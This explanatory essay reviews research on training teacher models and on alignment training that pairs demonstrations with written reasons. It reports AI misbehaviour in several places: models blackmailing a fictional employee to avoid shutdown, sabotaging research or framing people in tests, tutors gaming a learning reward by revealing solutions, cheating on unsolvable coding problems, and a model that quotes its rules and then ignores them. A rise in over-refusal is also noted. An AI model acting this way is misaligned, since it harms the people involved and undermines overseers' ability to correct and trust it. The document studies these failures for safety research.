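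The learning gain hardly differed between the four tutors, although the one trained without the checks gave away the solution twice as often as the one trained with all the rules. Testing the pupil on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden was not enough to make the reward favour teaching, because a pupil can copy the tutor's solution into its own half of the conversation and use it as a model in the test. Macina and colleagues conclude that telling the pupil the solution no longer raised the reward but lowered it only when the checks were in place, so training without them did not discourage telling.

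The gain is also a poor way to compare tutors. Two older tutors that revealed the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the pupil's own attempts during the conversation.

The checks didn't stop the smaller tutors from telling, since the four-billion-parameter tutor still did so in 31% of conversations. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9%, the same as before training. But its requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, and its guiding questions from 23.2% to 41.4%, although neither is part of the reward. Both kinds of move get the pupil to write down reasoning that will be available in the test.

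The same tutor stopped asking the pupil to work independently. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help, and the benefit shows over several problems, but the training measured progress after only one. A reward based on learning can therefore teach bad habits if the test comes too soon. All the evaluations used recorded or simulated conversations, so they don't show how much a human pupil would learn from these tutors.

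### The cost of a teacher and the students it suits

Each of these teachers trained with a particular simulated student and may have adapted to that student's quirks. Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other students. Cetin and colleagues' teacher trained with a 7-billion-parameter student and also helped a 32-billion-parameter one. Ma and colleagues reused their prepared teacher with a 0.6-billion-parameter student whose attempts it had never seen. That student reached 30.80%, compared with 29.64% for Relay-OPD. But the advantage for this smaller student was only half as large, and all the models in both projects came from the Qwen family.

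Macina and colleagues also tested their tutors in conditions less like those in training. In simulated conversations where a Google Gemini model played the pupil, the 27-billion-parameter tutor scored highest for supporting the pupil step by step, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models. When their instructions described good tutoring, the commercial models matched or beat it on most measures. Macina and colleagues warn that training with one unchanging pupil could fit a tutor to that pupil's weaknesses, and they recommend using a varied group.

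A student also changes as it learns. The unfinished attempts in Prep-OPD come from the student before distillation, but the student that the teacher later helps improves with every step. Cetin and colleagues suggest training teacher and student together so that the explanations keep up with the student. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) instead have one copy of a model invent practice problems for another copy that has stopped improving.

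Nearly all the training was on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Prep-OPD and the tutoring experiments require such a check. The RLT reward needs only a written solution, so it could in principle cover other subjects. But it would work badly for writing a letter of condolence, because many different letters would be equally good, and the probability of one particular letter is weak evidence of whether an explanation taught the student to write them.

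Training a teacher also takes computation before any student has learned anything. Cetin and colleagues needed only one machine with eight graphics processors, and their teacher can then write explanations for any number of students. In the tutoring experiments, a single reward requires a conversation of up to 22 turns, 16 test answers and an evaluation by another model. Ma and colleagues report that Prep-OPD took 16.42 GPU hours to reach its best result, compared with 18.75 for Relay-OPD, but these figures cover only the student's training. Their original teacher, with no extra training, brought the student to 45.33% when allowed to take over. A developer with one student to train would be preparing the teacher to gain another 2.3 points.

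## Showing the right action and explaining the reasons

The barista might throw away the first cup of the morning because there is cleaning fluid left in the machine, the machine is cold, or the beans are new. Each of these can be true or false, which makes eight situations. A rule for the robot must specify whether to keep the cup in each one, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. But in this kitchen all three are true first thing in the morning and false later in the day. The recordings therefore cover only two of the eight situations, however many days they last, and $2^6 = 64$ rules fit them perfectly.

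The barista could demonstrate the other six situations, but would have to wait for them or stage them. It is quicker to tell the robot to throw a cup away only if there is cleaning fluid in the machine, which leaves only one possible rule. Explaining the reason, that the fluid makes coffee taste of soap, could also help the robot with cases the rule doesn't mention, such as an unrinsed milk jug.

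### Telling people and showing them

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared words with demonstrations in a game with the same structure. The objects on the screen were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, making eight kinds, each worth plus or minus one point. A learner had eight seconds to collect objects without knowing what they were worth. The teacher, who could see the values, then either sent the learner messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each kind.

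Some pairs had a simple rule, such as "blue is good", while others had a combination, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", or a more complicated rule. In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners knew the values better after messages than after demonstrations, and the advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. People who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though this effect was weak.

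In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see where the good objects were but not their colours or shapes. Their messages had to refer to positions ("top left the top 2 are negative"), which helped little on the next level, where the objects were in different places. Learners did much worse with these messages, while demonstrations worked as well as before. Even when the rule was simple, pairs with such messages scored fewer points over the whole game than pairs with demonstrations. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had already found in *Show or Tell?* that demonstration is more robust than explanation when teacher and learner perceive different things. An explanation depends on concepts that both can connect to what they see.

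Good demonstrations can probably teach more than the ones in this game did. In the second experiment, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers played well but did not try to rule out mistaken interpretations. Teachers also found demonstrating easy, while their learners found it hard to work out the rule. The messages gave rules without reasons, since the value of a blue square was arbitrary. Sumers and colleagues add that people still rely on demonstration to teach dance, cooking and medical procedures, where the important details may be hard to put into words.

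### Refusals with and without reasons

Alignment training means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a chatbot will meet, so its behaviour in the remaining situations depends largely on which rule it learns from the ones they do cover.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a serious failure of this kind in 2025. It tested models from several developers in invented scenarios, for example as an email agent at a company. In one scenario, an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

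In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic attribute this mainly to gaps in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The failure was therefore partly due to situations missing from the training, as with a driving system trained without examples of the verge.

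Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of responses. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To demonstrate good behaviour, they had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave. Training on these responses lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the responses with the company's own reward model worked even less well.

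To get better responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it was writing, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training and again kept only responses in which the model resisted. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more fully, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 responses in every set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

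Another set of training data looked much less like the tests. In these conversations a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, with nothing to gain and no opportunity to misbehave. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automatic defences should be able to go without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold because the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and it suggests how they could make it.

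| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Plain refusals | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | about 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score of those compared on an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment. Such training can be harmful if it makes a model pass the test that would have revealed a wider problem.

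The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Reasons are also text to copy

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. But a language model learns to write the reasons in exactly the same way as it learns to write anything else. If $s$ is the situation, $r$ the written reasons and $a$ the decision that follows them, fine-tuning increases

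$$\log \pi(r, a \mid s) = \log \pi(r \mid s) + \log \pi(a \mid s, r)$$

The first term trains the model to produce reasons of this kind, and the second trains it to reach a decision that fits them. A model that has just written that using Kyle's affair would be coercion is unlikely to then threaten him. In a new scenario, it can write a suitable reason first and continue from it. On this view, the fuller responses are just demonstrations that show more of the expert's work, as written-out steps do in mathematics.

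The two sets of refusals also differed in more than their reasons, because the researchers generated the fuller responses afresh instead of adding reasons to the plain ones. The plain refusals also contained some reasons. In an example from the post, a model without extra instructions turns down a chance to sabotage a rival because this "would compromise my integrity". Kutasov and colleagues don't report a test with equally long responses that gave irrelevant reasons, which would have shown how much the content of the reasoning matters.

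The advice has the same problem. As the last step in producing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% rather than about 1%. The improvement may not come from the reasons alone, because the rewriting could also change the advice itself.

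### Identical demonstrations, different reasons

An experimenter can isolate the effect of reasons by keeping the demonstrations the same and presenting the reasons separately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a training stage between the initial training on ordinary text and the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this added stage, the model learns to predict documents that discuss its model spec, a statement of how it should behave and why.

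In their simplest experiment, they gave two copies of a Llama model with eight billion parameters different sets of documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie, for example. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

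Bayes' rule shows why the documents could have this effect. For a learner choosing between rules $A$ and $B$ after seeing demonstrations $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The cheese chats are about equally probable under both rules, so the last fraction is about 1 and the choice between them depends on what the learner believed beforehand. The documents change that belief. A language model doesn't literally calculate these odds, but the equation is a useful guide to what demonstrations can settle.

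The experiment gives clearer evidence than the comparison of plain and fuller refusals. Both Llama models copied the same answers word for word, so the length, style or quality of the answers can't explain the difference between them. The cheese demonstrations contributed to the result along with the documents, because models given only the documents and general chat training showed the values less strongly. But the demonstrations alone couldn't have determined which value the model adopted.

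Li and colleagues then studied scenarios like the one with Kyle, in which an email agent discovers that its company may replace it. They wrote a spec that explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools. Training on both the documents and the demonstrations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3, both models with 32 billion parameters. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone reduced it nearly as much.

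For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same models only on demonstrations that included written reasoning, and the rates were 48% and 14%. They modelled this training on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024 that trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. That method had already improved behaviour in situations outside the training data. The full method also includes reinforcement learning, which the comparison left out, so the figures don't show that the documents beat deliberative alignment as OpenAI uses it.

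The models that read the documents did better than this comparison group even when their demonstrations contained no written reasoning. This counts against the idea that reasons help only because the model copies them into its answers. But when Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, they found that with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 misbehaved almost as rarely without the documents as with them. With the documents, models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations, depending on the model and the type of demonstration, though this doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents.

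### Reasons or just more detail?

A spec that includes explanations for its rules is longer than one that doesn't, so its advantage could come from the extra detail. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split them into many smaller rules and was as long as the version with explanations.

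Both of the longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. They differed more in how often models misused their own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases after training on the bare rules, 12% with added detailed rules and 2% with added explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore reduced this misuse more than the same amount of extra rules did, though more detailed rules are also worth having.

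Kutasov and colleagues applied the same approach to Claude's constitution. They trained models on invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about it, together with stories about AIs that behave well. At best, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the text was written with blackmail tests in mind. The researchers think the stories help partly because they can narrate a character's reasons as well as its actions. But they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

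In the same study, models kept the benefit of the documents during reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers improved results slightly without giving any reasons, by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations where the tools were of no use. Their overall impression is that principles and demonstrations work best together, which agrees with the results of Li and colleagues. But wider coverage in the training data also helped, so missing explanations can't have been the whole problem.

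### Rewarding good behaviour without explaining it

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to get similar results by giving feedback on the model's own attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, the user is writing about a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the model cited. The model earns a high score if it clearly withdraws the claim, invents no new sources and offers only what it can defend.

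These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training without them, it did better on 44 of 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues had not built the training data around, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

They also trained a model on special conversations that were all about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. For example, its score for not cheating on programming problems that can't be solved honestly rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Learning only to give good medical answers wouldn't obviously make a model more honest about code, so it had probably learned something more general.

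In a comparison similar to the cheese experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the rewards instead of the reasons. They kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This led to no significant improvement on any of ten tests, whereas the original rewards led to significant improvement on seven. The topics of the conversations alone were therefore not enough to produce the improvement.

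In this method the written criteria affect the model only through its scores, so it never has to read or copy an explanation. A model can apparently learn a broad tendency from feedback alone, provided that somebody has worked out the underlying principle well enough to score thousands of answers by it. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't compare their method with documents or reasoned demonstrations, so we can't tell from the study which works better. Developers can also combine these methods, as Anthropic does.

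Some of the gain came with more refusals. The specially trained model refused 2.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 1.5% for the model without that training, and 23.9% of the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%. But where neither model refused, the specially trained one still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

### When the demonstrations disagree with the documents

Anthropic and OpenAI ran these studies on their own models, using many tests of their own. Li and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, used other companies' open models and published their code, which makes their method easier for outsiders to check. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda adapted that method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). They report that the model showed the intended traits even in situations unlike its training, and they credit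 the chat demonstrations in particular.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding outside test. Its models assign ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world. Some models trained on documents about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. Others trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work among qualified crews and never mentions cost. All the models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

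When the two choices differed, a model with 110 billion parameters followed the motive from its documents 90% of the time when that motive was the charter and 92% when it was profit. This confirms the cheese result in a new setting and with a much larger model, although the documents had no effect on a model with four billion parameters.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. These few examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

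Bayes' rule would lead one to expect this result, though it surprised Baines and colleagues. Suppose the documents have made a learner think the charter nine times as likely as profit. The 8,028 ambiguous demonstrations don't change these odds. If each of the others is ten times as probable under the profit motive, two of them are enough to change the odds from 9 to 1 for the charter to about 11 to 1 against it. The learner's conclusion was reasonable, because every demonstration that could distinguish the motives favoured profit. This is still bad news for developers, because a large collection of demonstrations may well contain a few per cent that contradict the intended principle.

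### Rules that nobody demonstrates

Documents would be most valuable if they could teach behaviour missing from the demonstrations. Baines and colleagues tested this with demonstrations that always followed the charter but never required two of its seven clauses. Documents about the charter raised correct use of those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Both models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, with or without the documents.

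Even this modest gain depended partly on demonstrations, because many of the documents described clerks working through particular cases. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models. In a second setting, models read about an invented programming language, "Python 4", and trained on programs that used only half of its unusual rules. The models followed the other half less often after this training than before.

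The charter is an imperfect test of explanations, though. One clause gives a run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with ties going to the crew that has waited longest. Someone who knew the reason for the first criterion still couldn't work out the second. In the researchers' instructions for writing the documents, the clerk's aim is to apply the charter exactly, which is a reason to obey the clauses but doesn't explain any of them. The results are stronger evidence against describing rules without demonstrating them than against explaining the values behind them. Li and colleagues also found that bare rules were the least effective kind of spec.

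### Later training and stated motives

Training a model on documents is useful only if the effects last through the rest of its training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an early attempt at such training with a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two versions still differed on questions similar to the documents. On more realistic tasks, in which the model acts as an agent, the researchers found no significant differences among the two versions and a model trained on neither set.

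These documents told stories about AIs and did not explain a spec, and no demonstrations of good behaviour followed them, so the experiment did not test the combination that worked for Li and colleagues. But other researchers have also seen the effect of documents fade. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of training values through documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The benefit lasted in Anthropic's experiment, where the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so whether it lasts may depend on whether later training supports the same values.

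The later training method can also matter. Baines and colleagues repeated the crew experiment with another model and compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, both on ambiguous cases. The charter documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

A model can learn to give the right reasons and still act on different ones, so none of this would have been obvious from talking to the models. The charter-trained model that had seen 2% conflicting demonstrations followed the charter 13% of the time, while the one that had seen none followed it 90% of the time. Yet both knew the charter, endorsed it about equally strongly, and claimed to prefer rules to profit about equally often.

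Writing out reasons also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. When Baines and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning and let it reason before answering, it often used the charter to narrow down the list of crews, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.
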